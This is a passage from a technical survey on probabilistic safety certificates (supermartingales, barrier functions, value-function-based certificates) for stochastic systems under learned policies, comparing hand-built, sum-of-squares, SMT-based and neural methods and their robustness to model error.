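Reach-avoid specifications require a lower bound on the probability of success. Suppose a function F is at most 1 on the target T, at most 0 on the unsafe set U, and satisfies F(x) ≤ E[F(next state)] everywhere else. These conditions do not guarantee that F(x) is a lower bound on the probability of reaching T safely. For example, if the policy keeps the system at a starting state outside T and U, F can equal 1 there and still meet the conditions, even though the probability of reaching T is 0.

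Xue gives two ways to exclude such functions. The first is to assume that the loop reaches T or leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1, as it does when the safe set is bounded and the noise is normally distributed. Every bounded F that meets the condition is then a valid lower bound, and the true probability is the largest of them. The second is to use a discount.

### What discounting does

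Consider a vehicle that reaches its goal with probability 0.1 at each step, crashes with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.1/0.11, about 0.909, and crashes with probability about 0.091.

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the value of the waiting state satisfies V = 0.9(0.1 + 0.89V), so V is about 0.452. If crashing earns the reward instead, V is about 0.045. Both values are about half the true probabilities because discounting multiplies the contribution of an event after t steps by γᵗ.

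The goal value, 0.452, is a loose but valid lower bound on the probability of success. The crash value needs to be an upper bound on the probability of a crash, but 0.045 is only half the true probability. It also violates the supermartingale condition, because its expected next value from the waiting state is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.045, or about 0.050, which is higher than 0.045.

This happens with every discount factor. Wherever the reward is zero, V(x) = γE[V(next state)], so V rises in expectation by a factor of 1/γ per step. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the crash value to 0.0901, which is still slightly below the true value.

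However, the discounted goal value V can give an upper bound on the crash probability, because W = 1 − V falls in expectation whenever V rises in expectation. W is 0 at the goal, 1 after a crash and 0.548 at the waiting state. From the waiting state, the expected next value of W is 0.497. Dividing W by 0.548 gives a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for p = 0.45.

Xue's discounted condition is

F(x) ≤ γE[F(next state)]

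at every state outside T and U, with F at most 1 on T and at most 0 on U, as before. Any bounded F that meets it is at most the discounted goal value, which is at most the true probability. The policy that never moves no longer causes a problem, because F(x) ≤ γF(x) forces F(x) to be at most 0.

As γ tends to 1, the discounted value tends to the true probability. So if the true probability is strictly above p, some γ below 1 gives a function that proves it. For the vehicle, γ = 0.99 gives a lower bound of 83% and γ = 0.999 gives 90%. The same construction as above gives a RASM from a given starting state for every p strictly below the true probability, provided W is allowed to be discontinuous.

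These probabilities can jump at the edge of the unsafe set, so polynomials and neural networks, which are continuous, cannot always represent them exactly. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) looks for continuous functions in the reach-avoid case, and notes that existence results for stochastic systems are comparatively underexplored.

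### Why ordinary rewards fall short

For a general reward r, the Bellman equation is V(x) = r(x) + γE[V(next state)]. If r(x) is never positive before the run ends, V meets Xue's inequality. So a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty for crashing and a small penalty for each step still give a valid lower bound on the probability of success, though each penalty makes the bound looser.

But engineers often add bonuses for partial progress, because a policy rewarded only at the goal learns slowly. A single positive bonus can invalidate the bound. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a policy earns 0.009 for every step near the goal. If it hovers there forever, its value is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, even though it never reaches the goal.

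Bonuses can also make a good policy fail the check. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[V(next state)] − V(x) = ((1 − γ)V(x) − r(x))/γ

so V rises only where it is greater than r(x)/(1 − γ), the value of collecting the present reward for ever. Suppose a robot always reaches its goal, receives 1 there, and receives another 1 at a checkpoint ten steps earlier. With γ = 0.9, V is 1.35 at the checkpoint and 0.39 one step later. C − V therefore rises at that step for any constant C, although the robot is on its way to certain success.

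A bonus of γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) for moving from x to x′ is harmless if Φ is bounded and zero wherever runs end. The discounted bonuses along a run from x then sum to −Φ(x), so adding Φ to the learned value function recovers the original one.

### Learning a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Xue's discounted equation to train a policy that reaches its target safely with probability at least p while minimizing energy use or some other cost. Learning the equation directly is slow because its only positive reward is at the target. Training γ along with V doesn't help either, since the equation can then be satisfied with γ close to zero, where V gives almost no information about success.

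They therefore use two functions to define V. The function h is M on the unsafe set and −M elsewhere, for some M > 0. The function g is −M on the target and positive elsewhere, and it can vary from state to state to guide learning. Low values are now good, and V is the solution of

V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γE[V(next state)]}}

Taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never moves two values further apart, and the factor γ brings them closer. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side therefore converges to the equation's only bounded solution. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(x) < 0, the loop reaches the target safely from x with probability at least −V(x)/M.

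The proof sets F = −V/M, so F equals 1 on the target. Suppose V(x) is negative at a state x outside the target and the unsafe set. The minimum can't be g(x), which is positive, so V(x) = γE[V(next state)] and F meets Xue's condition with equality. At all remaining states, F is at most 0. Counting those states as unsafe can only lower the probability of success, so Xue's result gives the bound.

For the vehicle with γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.407, compared with 0.452 from Xue's equation. It is lower because a crash contributes −1 to F instead of 0. As γ tends to 1, the new bound tends to 0.909 − 0.091 = 0.818, so it cannot certify the true value of 0.909 for any discount factor. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

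Discounting weakens the bound further on long tasks, because a run that succeeds after T steps contributes only γᵀ. The experiments use γ = 0.999 and p = 0.5. A policy that always succeeds but needs 693 steps has a bound just below 0.5, so the theorem can't certify it.

To compensate, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by φ(x), the average of γᵀ over successful runs from x. The vehicle's φ is about 0.497, and 0.407/0.497 gives back 0.818. With exact values of V and φ, the quotient never exceeds the true probability, because Xue's discounted value is φ(x) times that probability and F is no larger than that value. But they have to estimate φ from simulated successes, and φ satisfies no Bellman equation that could be checked state by state. An estimate of 0.4 for the vehicle would give a quotient of 1.02, which is too large to be a probability. Pan and colleagues say that the rescaled value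 isn't a certified bound, and they use it only as a training objective.

A certified upper bound on φ would make the division valid. If every successful run from x takes at least m steps, then φ(x) ≤ γᵐ, so one can divide by γᵐ. One could obtain m from the distance to the target and the longest possible step.

The experiments include two simulated walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 10% random noise in their actions. With the compensation factor in both cases, training on the max-min equation gave higher success rates than training on Xue's equation with a fixed γ for the same number of iterations:

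| Task | Xue's equation | Max-min equation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, noisy | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| PointGoal, deterministic | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing, deterministic | 47.1% | 87.6% |

These figures support the training method, but they are frequencies over simulated runs. Nobody checked the learned V over every state, and the theorem applies to the exact solution, which the network only approximates. The convergence proof doesn't verify the learned V either, since it concerns finite systems and shows only that the policy approaches a local optimum of the rescaled objective.

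### Value functions for temporal-logic specifications

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues give two rewards for which a value function yields a Streett supermartingale for a pair (A, B). In both cases the certificate is W = C − V, where C is the largest value V could have.

For the first reward, let D be the set of states from which the loop stays outside both A and B for ever with probability 1. The reward is 1 at every step spent in B or D, and 0 elsewhere, so C = 1/(1 − γ). The theorem assumes that

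- the loop starts in a supporting invariant I and never leaves it;
- from every state in I, the loop reaches B or D with probability 1;
- from every state of I that is in A but not in B, the expected time to reach B or D is at most some constant H.

W is nonnegative because V is at most C. Outside B and D the reward is zero, so V rises by a factor of 1/γ per step in expectation and W falls by (1/γ − 1)V(x). It remains to show that this fall can't become arbitrarily small at states in A but not in B. If the loop first reaches B or D after τ steps, it collects at least 1 there, so V(x) ≥ E[γ^τ]. By Jensen's inequality this is at least γᴴ. W therefore falls by at least

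(1/γ − 1)γᴴ = (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹

Inside D, the loop receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so V = C and W stays at zero. There is no condition to check in B.

Abate and colleagues illustrate this with an example from their SMT method, the loop xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + ωₜ, which starts from 100 with noise of at most 0.1 per step and must settle between −1 and 1. Here B is empty and D consists of the settled states, which the loop reaches within seven steps. With k steps to go, V = γᵏ/(1 − γ), so

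W = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

W is a discounted count of the remaining steps, and it becomes the ordinary ranking supermartingale as γ tends to 1. For γ = 0.99, W is 6.79 with seven steps to go and 5.85 with six. This decrease of γ⁶, about 0.94, is the smallest. It is a hundred times the general bound for H = 7, because the loop never leaves D and so collects 100 on arrival instead of 1.

Using this reward requires knowing D, which depends on the policy and is usually impractical to compute. But if the task requires the loop to visit a set T infinitely often, A contains every state, so D is empty and the reward is just 1 in T. Policies trained with limit-deterministic Büchi automata have specifications of this form.

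The second reward requires no knowledge of D. It is r_B > 0 in B, −r_A < 0 in A outside B, and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is γ at states with a reward and 1 at all others. The loop must again start in an invariant and stay there. From every state in I, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B must be at most H. The rewards must also satisfy

r_B/r_A ≥ (1/γᴴ⁺¹ − 1)/(1 − γ)

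Then W = C − V, with C = r_B/(1 − γ), is a Streett supermartingale. At a state in A but not in B, the Bellman equation gives

E[V(next state)] − V(x) = r_A + (1 − γ)E[V(next state)]

The limit on visits to A and the size of r_B together keep V at or above −r_A(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), so the right-hand side is at least r_Aγᴴ. Without this bound, a very negative V could make the right-hand side zero or less. At states outside both A and B, the reward is zero and there is no discount, so V and W stay constant in expectation.

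For the loop above with γ = 0.99 and H = 7, r_B must be at least 8.4 times r_A, and Abate and colleagues use r_B = 10 and r_A = 1. For H = 100, the ratio must be about 176. Standard convergence arguments for reinforcement learning don't apply directly when some steps have no discount. The operator still converges over several steps under the assumption on visits to A, but how the undiscounted steps affect learning from samples is an open question.

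### The grid experiment

Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. Zones a to e are places of interest, and h marks holes. For each of eight specifications, they chose one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed V exactly by solving a system of linear equations, took the reachable states as the invariant, and checked the certificate conditions at every one.

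All the certificates for the satisfying policies were valid, and none of those for the failing policies were. The model checker PRISM confirmed probabilities of 1 for the satisfying policies and gave these for the failing ones:

| Specification | Streett pairs | Failing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach b | 1 | 17.6% |
| Reach b, never enter h | 1 | 45.3% |
| Eventually stay in e, never enter h | 2 | 10.5% |
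| Visit b infinitely often | 1 | 21.7% |
| Visit a and b infinitely often, never enter h | 1 | 83.3% |
| If a or b recurs for ever, eventually avoid e | 2 | 2.1% |
| Visit c, then d, then a and b infinitely often, never enter h | 1 | 7.7% |
| If a recurs for ever, so does b or c | 1 | 7.4% |

The certificate conditions are sound, so no policy with a probability below 1 can satisfy them, and the rejections mainly confirm that the code is correct. The acceptances illustrate the theorem, but on a system small enough for PRISM to solve exactly. The experiment involved no learned value function and no continuous states, and Abate and colleagues leave both to future work.

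### What the theorem adds to a check

The theorem assumes much of what we want to prove. Its second assumption for the first reward, that the loop reaches B or D with probability 1, is equivalent to satisfying the specification within I. An engineer with a trained policy doesn't know whether the assumption holds.

Abate and colleagues state that the guarantee comes from checking W. If the inequalities hold at every state of the invariant, the policy satisfies the specification, even if nobody can verify the theorem's assumptions. The theorem gives a reason to try V as a candidate, because it shows that an exact value function will pass the check for a good policy with bounded expected times.

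The bound H must hold at every relevant state, which is more than Streett supermartingales require. Kura and Unno's countdown program, whose countdowns keep getting longer, has the simple certificate m + 1, where m is the number of steps left in the countdown. The value function's decrease is proportional to γᵐ, so no single ε works for all m. The same problem can occur on any unbounded state space where a policy may start arbitrarily far from its goal.

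The result also covers only properties that hold with probability 1. If the vehicle above has to reach its goal, it succeeds with probability 0.909. W stays constant after a crash instead of decreasing, so the check fails and gives no partial guarantee. One could combine the method with a stochastic invariant and use C − V only inside it, but the paper doesn't attempt this and takes the invariant as given.

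### How much error a certificate tolerates

If a learned value function V̂ differs from V by at most δ at every state, the expected change in C − V̂ differs from the expected change in C − V by at most 2δ. C − V̂ is therefore guaranteed to keep decreasing in expectation only if 2δ is less than the margin, which is (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ in general.

For γ = 0.99 and H = 100 the margin is 0.0037, so δ must be below about 0.0019, while V can be as large as 100. This γ gives the largest margin for H = 100, and the best margin for other values of H is about 0.37/H. If the loop stays in the rewarded set once it arrives, the margin is γᴴ⁻¹, or 0.37, and δ can be as large as 0.18. With a neural network, the same margin must also cover the grid check's allowance for states between the grid points.

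Some conditions leave no room for error in W. Under the first reward, W is constant in D, and under the second, it stays level at every state outside both A and B, so any error there can make it rise. If D is known, one can set W to zero in D. The second reward was meant for cases where D is unknown, so a W learned with it would need some other correction.

Xue's discounted condition allows any discount factor below 1, so training with a smaller γ than the one used for checking creates slack. For the vehicle, the value trained with γ = 0.9 is 0.452. When the condition is checked with γ = 0.999, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.502, which leaves a gap of 0.05. The gap is proportional to V(x), so it vanishes at states with almost no chance of success. Counting those states as unsafe avoids this problem but lowers the bound slightly.

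### The deterministic precursor

An earlier result for systems without noise tolerates far larger errors. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of 1 for every safe step and ends the run with a reward of 0 when the state becomes unsafe. It uses the optimal value function V*, which assumes the best possible action at every step.

If some policy can keep the system safe forever from x, then V*(x) = 1/(1 − γ). From every other state a violation is inevitable, and the proof assumes it happens within H steps, so V* is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) there. For any threshold R between these two values, V* − R is a control barrier function. It is negative at every state where a violation is inevitable, and wherever it is nonnegative, some action keeps it nonnegative.

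A learned function only has to put each state on the correct side of the gap between the two levels, which it does if its error is everywhere below half the gap, γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this bound is about 45 on a scale of 100, although the paper gives 47. For H = 100, it is still about 18, roughly ten thousand times the general tolerance for the Streett certificate.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and sampled states to measure how often the barrier conditions held. A plain network had an average return of 493 out of 500, but the conditions held at only 48% of the sampled states. Limiting the output to the range of V* raised this to 75%, and also training the network to output zero at unsafe states raised it to about 100%.

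Tan and colleagues then used the learned function to override random actions that it classified as unsafe. Even the best version didn't prevent every violation, which they attribute to their measure providing statistical evidence from samples, not a proof. They also ran the method on three simulated walking robots but didn't verify the barrier conditions there.

The gap between the two levels disappears when the system is noisy. With γ = 0.99, a state that crashes at the next step with probability 0.366 and otherwise stays safe forever has a value of 63.4. A state that is certain to crash at step 101 has the same value, so no threshold on V can separate the two, even though the first has a 63% chance of permanent safety and the second has none.

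## How hand-built, SMT-based and learned certificates compare

Methods for constructing a certificate differ in which systems they can handle, how tight their bounds are and how long they take. The table has separate columns for sum-of-squares (SOS) and piecewise-constant barriers and covers only systems with noise.

| | By hand | Sum of squares | Piecewise constant | SMT, fixed template | Trained network |
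|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Simple enough for algebra | Polynomial, or with affine bounds | Any with bounds on transition probabilities | Linear or polynomial pieces | Any with bounds on the next state |
| Neural policy | Rarely | Through affine bounds | Through affine bounds | Only very small ones | Yes, and training can change it |
| Choice of template | A person's guess | Degrees of barrier and multipliers | Grid | Linear or low-degree polynomial | Number of layers and units |
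| Final check | Algebra | Recheck of the solver's answer | Arithmetic on each cell | SMT solver or Farkas' lemma | Bounds on a grid, or SMT solver |
| Tightness | Excellent if the guess fits | Poor at low degree | Good on a fine grid | Often poor for linear templates | Better than low-degree templates |
| Time | A person's | 0.01 seconds to an hour | 0.4 seconds to 36 minutes | 0.1 seconds to 30 hours | 6 seconds to several hours |
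| Most state variables | No fixed limit | 6 | 4 | 4, without a rigorous check | 4, in half the runs |
| Meaning of a failed search | None | No certificate at these degrees, barring numerical error | No useful bound on this grid, if the solver is exact | No certificate in the template, if the solver finishes | None |

The times and dimensions come from experiments on different problems and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

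### Searching and checking

A certificate can be both learned and SMT-based, because "learned" describes how it is found and "SMT-based" often describes how it is checked. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train a network by gradient descent and then check it with the SMT solver Z3. Gradient descent can also set the values of a piecewise-constant barrier, which contains no network and needs only arithmetic to check.

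The method used to find a certificate may not suit the method used to check it. Peruffo and colleagues report that SMT solvers had difficulty with the polynomials that SOS optimisation produced. An SOS program may therefore take only a second to return a polynomial that an SMT solver cannot rigorously confirm.

The meaning of a failed search depends on the method. Farkas' lemma can show that no linear certificate exists for a given invariant, but a failed training run is much weaker evidence that no certificate exists. On one program, Abate and colleagues trained the same kind of network ten times from different random seeds, and two runs failed even though the other eight produced a valid certificate.

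### SOS tools against each other

Mazouz and colleagues compared the SOS method in their toolbox, *StochasticBarrier.jl*, with two older SOS tools, PRoTECT and StochasticBarrierFunctions, on six systems with one to six state variables. All three tools used the same semidefinite solver and a ten-step horizon. The paper's "over 30 case studies" seem to be the 32 rows of its two result tables, where each row is a different polynomial degree or grid for one of the systems.

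The abstract says that StochasticBarrier.jl is up to four orders of magnitude faster than its closest competitor, PRoTECT, and the introduction says up to 1,000 times faster for successful searches. The results support a smaller speedup of about 60 to 370 times, based on the only six runs in which both tools give a useful bound, all on the same two-dimensional linear system. The claim of four orders of magnitude matches a single run, on a quadrotor model with six state variables. PRoTECT spent over two and a half hours on it without finding a barrier, while StochasticBarrier.jl proved a safety probability of 89% in 0.14 seconds.

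In the six runs where both tools succeed, the reported probabilities agree to two decimal places, so the gain is in speed. However, the constants listed for PRoTECT at degree 24 would limit the failure probability to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. This can't be a valid bound, because from some starting states noise carries the system out of the safe set by step ten with probability above 10⁻⁴. There may be a numerical error in the solver's result, or the constants may be on a different scale, since Mazouz and colleagues say that PRoTECT computes its probability differently and that they adjusted for this.

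The cases where only the new toolbox succeeds are less convincing than they look. One models three rooms that start between 18 and 19 degrees and must stay between 17 and 29. The printed equations contain no heating, and the outside temperature is 10 degrees. Without noise, the rooms would cool to about 15 or 16 degrees within ten steps, yet the table lists a safety probability of 1.00.

The Van der Pol oscillator has a similar problem, and the table again reports 1.00. Its two variables start between −5 and 5 and must stay between −6 and 6. From the corner (5, 5), the printed equations give (5.5, −7.5) after one step, which is unsafe. The paper's sample configuration uses a different equation, but the state still leaves the safe square from this corner.

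Either the paper describes these two systems wrongly or the certificates are invalid. PRoTECT's failure to find a barrier is correct for the systems as printed. In a third system, a thermostat, the room temperature as printed falls from 20 degrees to about 1 degree in one step. The printed value of 0.6 is probably a misprint for 0.06, which keeps the room near 20 degrees.

### Polynomials against piecewise-constant barriers

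Mazouz and colleagues also compared their SOS method with the three piecewise-constant solvers described earlier. On a second two-dimensional linear system, an SOS barrier of degree 30 took 36 minutes to compute and guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.90. The duality-based linear program, using 64 cells, guaranteed at least 0.99 in 0.44 seconds. The true failure probability is below 0.02%, so almost all of the 10% failure probability allowed by the SOS bound is due to the method's conservatism.

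SOS can probably do better than this result. Amorese and Lahijanian's two-dimensional example has the same dynamics and noise but a smaller safe set, and they obtained a guarantee of 0.997 in under three seconds with multipliers of degree 16. Mazouz and colleagues' toolbox uses multipliers of degree two by default. If their experiment kept that setting and the horizons match, the low degree explains much of the gap between SOS and the piecewise-constant barriers.

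The pendulum experiment is closer to verifying a learned policy, since it uses the earlier neural-network model of a pendulum under a neural controller. On 120 cells, SOS guaranteed 0.93 and all the piecewise-constant solvers guaranteed 0.88. On 480 cells, SOS reached 0.94 and the piecewise-constant solvers reached 0.96 or 0.97. Which method does better depends on the grid, so the claim that piecewise-constant barriers consistently outperform SOS is too strong.

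For a four-dimensional model of a wheeled robot, SOS took half an hour on 1,250 cells and gave no guarantee. The dual linear program guaranteed 0.65 in 27 minutes, and gradient descent guaranteed 0.64 in 15 seconds. The hundredfold gain in speed seems worth the loss of 0.01. The robot follows a conventional feedback law, so this result is not direct evidence about neural policies.

### Bernstein polynomials against SOS

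Amorese and Lahijanian introduced the Bernstein method for barriers, but SOS barriers did better in their experiments, which makes the result more credible than if their own method had won. They ran both methods on the same laptop processor with an 8 GB memory limit, and gave SOS barriers twice the Bernstein degree, which they considered comparable in expressive power.

On the simple problem with two state variables, the best Bernstein barrier guaranteed 0.997 in 68 seconds, and SOS guaranteed 0.998 in about two seconds. On a harder version with narrow obstacles near the starting region, the best guarantees fell to 0.176 for Bernstein and 0.412 for SOS. With three state variables, the best guarantees on the simple problem were 0.732 for Bernstein and 0.997 for SOS. On the hard problem, the Bernstein method gave no guarantee at the lowest setting and ran out of memory at higher ones, while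 SOS reached 0.298.

Tuning made a large difference in the same experiments. On the hard three-dimensional problem, an SOS barrier of degree 12 gave no guarantee with multipliers of degree 4 and a guarantee of 0.180 with multipliers of degree 12. A comparison that tries only one multiplier degree can therefore make SOS look useless on a problem where it works.

### Networks against polynomials

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) is an early comparison of networks with SOS on noisy systems. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each. Both the training loss and the final check used linear bound propagation.

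The comparison covered three systems over ten steps. On a linear system, the sum-of-squares (SOS) guarantee rose from 69.1% at degree 4 to 99.976% at degree 15, while the network reached 99.997%. On a polynomial system with oddly shaped unsafe regions, SOS guaranteed 68.1% at degree 13 and failed at degree 15, while the network guaranteed 99.2%. On a car with three state variables, SOS found no useful barrier, and the network guaranteed 87.0%.

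The network took a few hours to train on each system. SOS took minutes on the linear system, where the extra training brought almost no improvement. The case for networks is stronger on the polynomial system, because a polynomial certificate of moderate degree can't easily follow the shape of the unsafe regions.

The car result is weaker evidence, because a short argument by hand proves that the car is safe with 100% probability. The car moves 0.1 per step, and noise affects only its heading. It starts 0.95 from the nearest unsafe region and drives parallel to the edge in its first step, so it can get at most 0.9 closer within the ten-step horizon. The 13% failure probability that the network allows therefore comes entirely from the method. Before training anything for a short horizon, it is worth working out how far the system can travel.

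### Networks against linear templates

Abate and colleagues bounded the probability that a small randomized program ever violates an assertion, with no limit on the length of the run. Some of their 17 programs model unreliable hardware and others model a robot near a hazard.

The networks have at most four hidden ReLU units. The loss penalises violations of the supermartingale conditions and high values at the initial states, since those initial values determine the bound. Z3 then checks the conditions over the whole state space, and a binary search looks for the smallest bound Z3 can prove. If Z3 finds a violating state, that state is added to the training set.

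The baseline searches for a linear certificate with Farkas' lemma. Unlike the networks, it needs an invariant, which the researchers supplied by hand and sometimes strengthened with an educated guess.

The baseline, which uses linear certificates, found none for four programs, while the networks gave bounds between about 4% and 12%. The networks also gave clearly tighter bounds on six other programs. For a robot on a road beside a cliff, the bound on the probability of falling dropped from 45% to under 6%. The linear certificates were slightly tighter on the remaining seven programs, where each network had a single unit. Those networks could represent little more than a linear function, and training did not find the best one.

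The method based on Farkas' lemma took less than 0.4 seconds for each program it solved. Training and checking together took between 6 seconds and about four minutes on average. The reported bounds are averages over successful runs, and at least eight of the ten runs succeeded on every program except one.

That exception involves a choice between two training losses. One uses an exact formula for the expected next value, and the other averages over sampled next states. The exact version usually gave slightly tighter bounds, but it failed on a program whose formula contains jumps, where the sampled version succeeded in all ten runs. The final check with Z3 still requires an exact formula in both versions.

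For some of these programs, one can compute the true failure probability and see how loose each bound is. In one hardware program, a counter goes from 1 to 10 and faults become more likely once it reaches 4. The true failure probability is about 11.8%. The linear certificate gives an upper bound of 18.2%, and a network with two hidden layers lowers the bound to about 13.6%, which removes most of the excess over the true value.

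The result is very different for a robot that starts at position 10 and moves either forward by 1 or back by 2, with equal probability. It stops once it is below 0 and must not pass 100. The linear certificate limits the failure probability to 9.9% and the network to 2.7%. Now take

W(x) = φ^(x − 100), with φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618

A forward move multiplies W by φ and a backward move divides it by φ². The average factor is (φ + 1/φ²)/2 = 1, so W is a supermartingale. It is at least 1 beyond position 100 and about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ at the start. Deriving this certificate takes a few lines of algebra, and its bound is about 10¹⁷ times tighter than the network's, because three ReLU units can't closely approximate an exponential over 100 positions.

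This example is unusually well suited to a hand-built certificate because the robot takes the same two steps with the same probabilities everywhere. Under most learned policies, the step probabilities vary with position, so the exponential no longer fits exactly and the hand-built certificate may lose its advantage.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Nearly all these experiments were run by people proposing one of the methods. They chose the benchmarks and sometimes also wrote the competitor's code. Mathiesen and colleagues reimplemented the SOS method, and Abate and colleagues compared their networks only with linear templates, not polynomials. Such choices can easily make one method look generally better than another.

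The probabilities are also for different events. Abate et al. bound the probability of failure over an unlimited run, while Mazouz et al. and Mathiesen et al. bound it over ten steps. Mathiesen et al. set the barrier to zero outside the region they study, so a run that leaves the region counts as harmless. In the experiments of Mazouz et al. and of Amorese and Lahijanian, leaving the region counts as unsafe. A 99% guarantee in one paper may therefore be harder to achieve than a 99.9% guarantee in another.

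Errors in the published set-ups are another reason for caution. Mathiesen and colleagues found that the printed parameters of a benchmark in the earlier SOS work make the system unstable, so they had to choose new ones. Abate and colleagues print a program whose true failure probability is 1.98%, slightly above all three bounds they report for it. If the program's counter starts at 1 instead of 0, the true value is 1.78% and the bounds hold, so the listing is probably wrong. Anyone relying on such a comparison should rerun the code and check the certificate against the intended equations.

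Among the head-to-head studies above, only the pendulum example from Mazouz and colleagues involves a neural policy, and even there the certificate covers a network that imitates the closed loop. Badings and colleagues certified large neural policies, but they compared only versions of the learned method. None of these studies tests all three kinds of certificate (hand-built or convex, SMT-based, and learned) on the same stochastic system with the same neural policy. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but without one it is impossible to say which route is best for learned control in general.

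### Choosing a route

For a system with few variables and regular steps, it makes sense to try an exponential or quadratic function by hand first. This takes minutes, and the examples above show it can beat a search by many orders of magnitude.

SOS suits polynomial systems, and linear ones with up to about six state variables. It is better to raise the degree of the multipliers before concluding that the barrier's degree is too low. For programs built from linear pieces, Farkas' lemma is fast enough to try first. A small network checked by an SMT solver is a reasonable next step if no linear certificate exists or the bound is too loose.

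For a fixed neural policy with two to four state variables and a finite horizon, the piecewise-constant barrier looks like the best starting point. Once the transition bounds are available, gradient descent gives a bound within seconds or minutes. For reach-avoid tasks without a time limit, or when the policy may change, the learner-verifier loop with a logarithmic certificate has the strongest published results. For neural policies with more than four state variables, none of the methods compared here has worked reliably.

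Certificates built by different methods can also be combined. If two functions are valid certificates for the same loop and unsafe set, so is their pointwise minimum. For barriers that may rise in expectation, the minimum uses the larger of the two values of β. With β = 0, each starting state gets the better of the two bounds, so a quick hand-built certificate is still useful after a longer search succeeds.

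## Errors in the model and monitoring after deployment

A certificate proves its bound for the dynamics and noise distribution in the model. If the real machine has more friction or stronger noise than the model, the expected-decrease condition can fail on the machine even though the proof is correct.

### A wrong noise level

For the earlier loop xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.1ωₜ, the barrier exp(25(x² − 1)) limited the failure probability over ten steps to about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the real noise is twice as strong, so that the last term is 0.2ωₜ, the expected next value of this barrier is infinite from every state, and no β satisfies the condition. The true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁴, over a million times higher than the bound.

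The barrier x⁴ fails too. Its expected value can now rise by 0.00576 in a step, more than the 0.00036 allowed in the proof. Its bound of 0.0037 is still true, but the certificate no longer proves it.

A margin in the condition can keep a certificate valid when the noise is larger than the model assumes. For the certificate x⁴, the required β grows with the fourth power of the noise level. If we choose β = 0.00144, four times the minimum, the certificate is valid for every noise level up to 0.141, but the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.0037 to 0.0145.

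The same idea works for errors in the dynamics. Suppose the real next state is always within e of the modelled one for the same noise. The expected next value of W then differs by at most L_W e, where L_W is the Lipschitz constant of W. A certificate that falls by ε per step therefore tolerates any e below ε/L_W.

A certificate whose condition holds with equality leaves no margin for error in the model. For example, the robot's certificate from the first section, 3^(100(x − 10)), rises in expectation if the slip probability is above 1/4. Replacing the 3 with a 2 lowers the expected factor per step from 1 to (3/4)(1/2) + (1/4)(2) = 0.875, and the factor stays at or below 1 for slip probabilities up to 1/3. But the bound on the probability of ever slipping back to 10.05 weakens from 1/243 to 1/32.

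### Certificates for a set of models

The function 2^(100(x − 10)) is a robust certificate, which means it is valid for every model in a set. It stays valid even if the slip probability changes during the run, as long as that probability never exceeds 1/3.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, let the certificate depend on the unknown parameter u as well as on the state. They treat u as an extra state variable that never changes, so the existing proofs apply without modification. For the robot with slip probability u < 1/2, one such certificate is

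W(x, u) = ((1 − u)/u)^(100(x − 10))

The expected factor by which W is multiplied at each step is exactly 1 for every u. W is the function with base 3 when u = 1/4 and the one with base 2 when u = 1/3. However, u has to stay constant during a run, because a change in u could make W jump upwards.

The algorithm uses polynomial templates and an SMT solver to search for a certificate over a box of parameter values. If it finds none, it splits the box and tries again. The test problem is a one-dimensional random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. For each box, the algorithm tries to prove either that some policy achieves this or that every policy fails with probability at least 0.1. With the solver MathSAT5, it settled at least 85% of the parameter range in 91 to 144 seconds on three versions of the problem. With Z3, it exceeded the 15-minute limit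 on two of them.

The policies may also depend on u, in which case a machine using them would have to measure u. A fixed neural policy avoids this problem, but each unknown parameter adds a dimension to the region the verifier must check.

A certificate that is robust to changes in the listed parameters may not be robust to other errors in the model. One of the certificates that Mallik and Žikelić publish covers a range of drifts, but its value falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, so a tiny error outside the parameter set could invalidate it.

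The set can also consist of noise distributions. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) assumes that the true noise distribution at each step lies within a Wasserstein distance θ of a nominal one.

This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the noise is added to the state, the expected value of W changes by at most L_W θ, so the certificate needs a margin of that size. For normally distributed noise, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.141 corresponds to a θ of about 0.033.

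In practice, θ has to come from data. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) computes a θ from noise samples that is large enough to include the true distribution with a chosen confidence. But *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) notes that sampling-based motion planners usually treat θ as a tuning parameter, probably because a guaranteed value takes too many samples and too much computation. A tuned θ may work well, but it doesn't guarantee that the true noise distribution is included.

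### Certificates from sampled data

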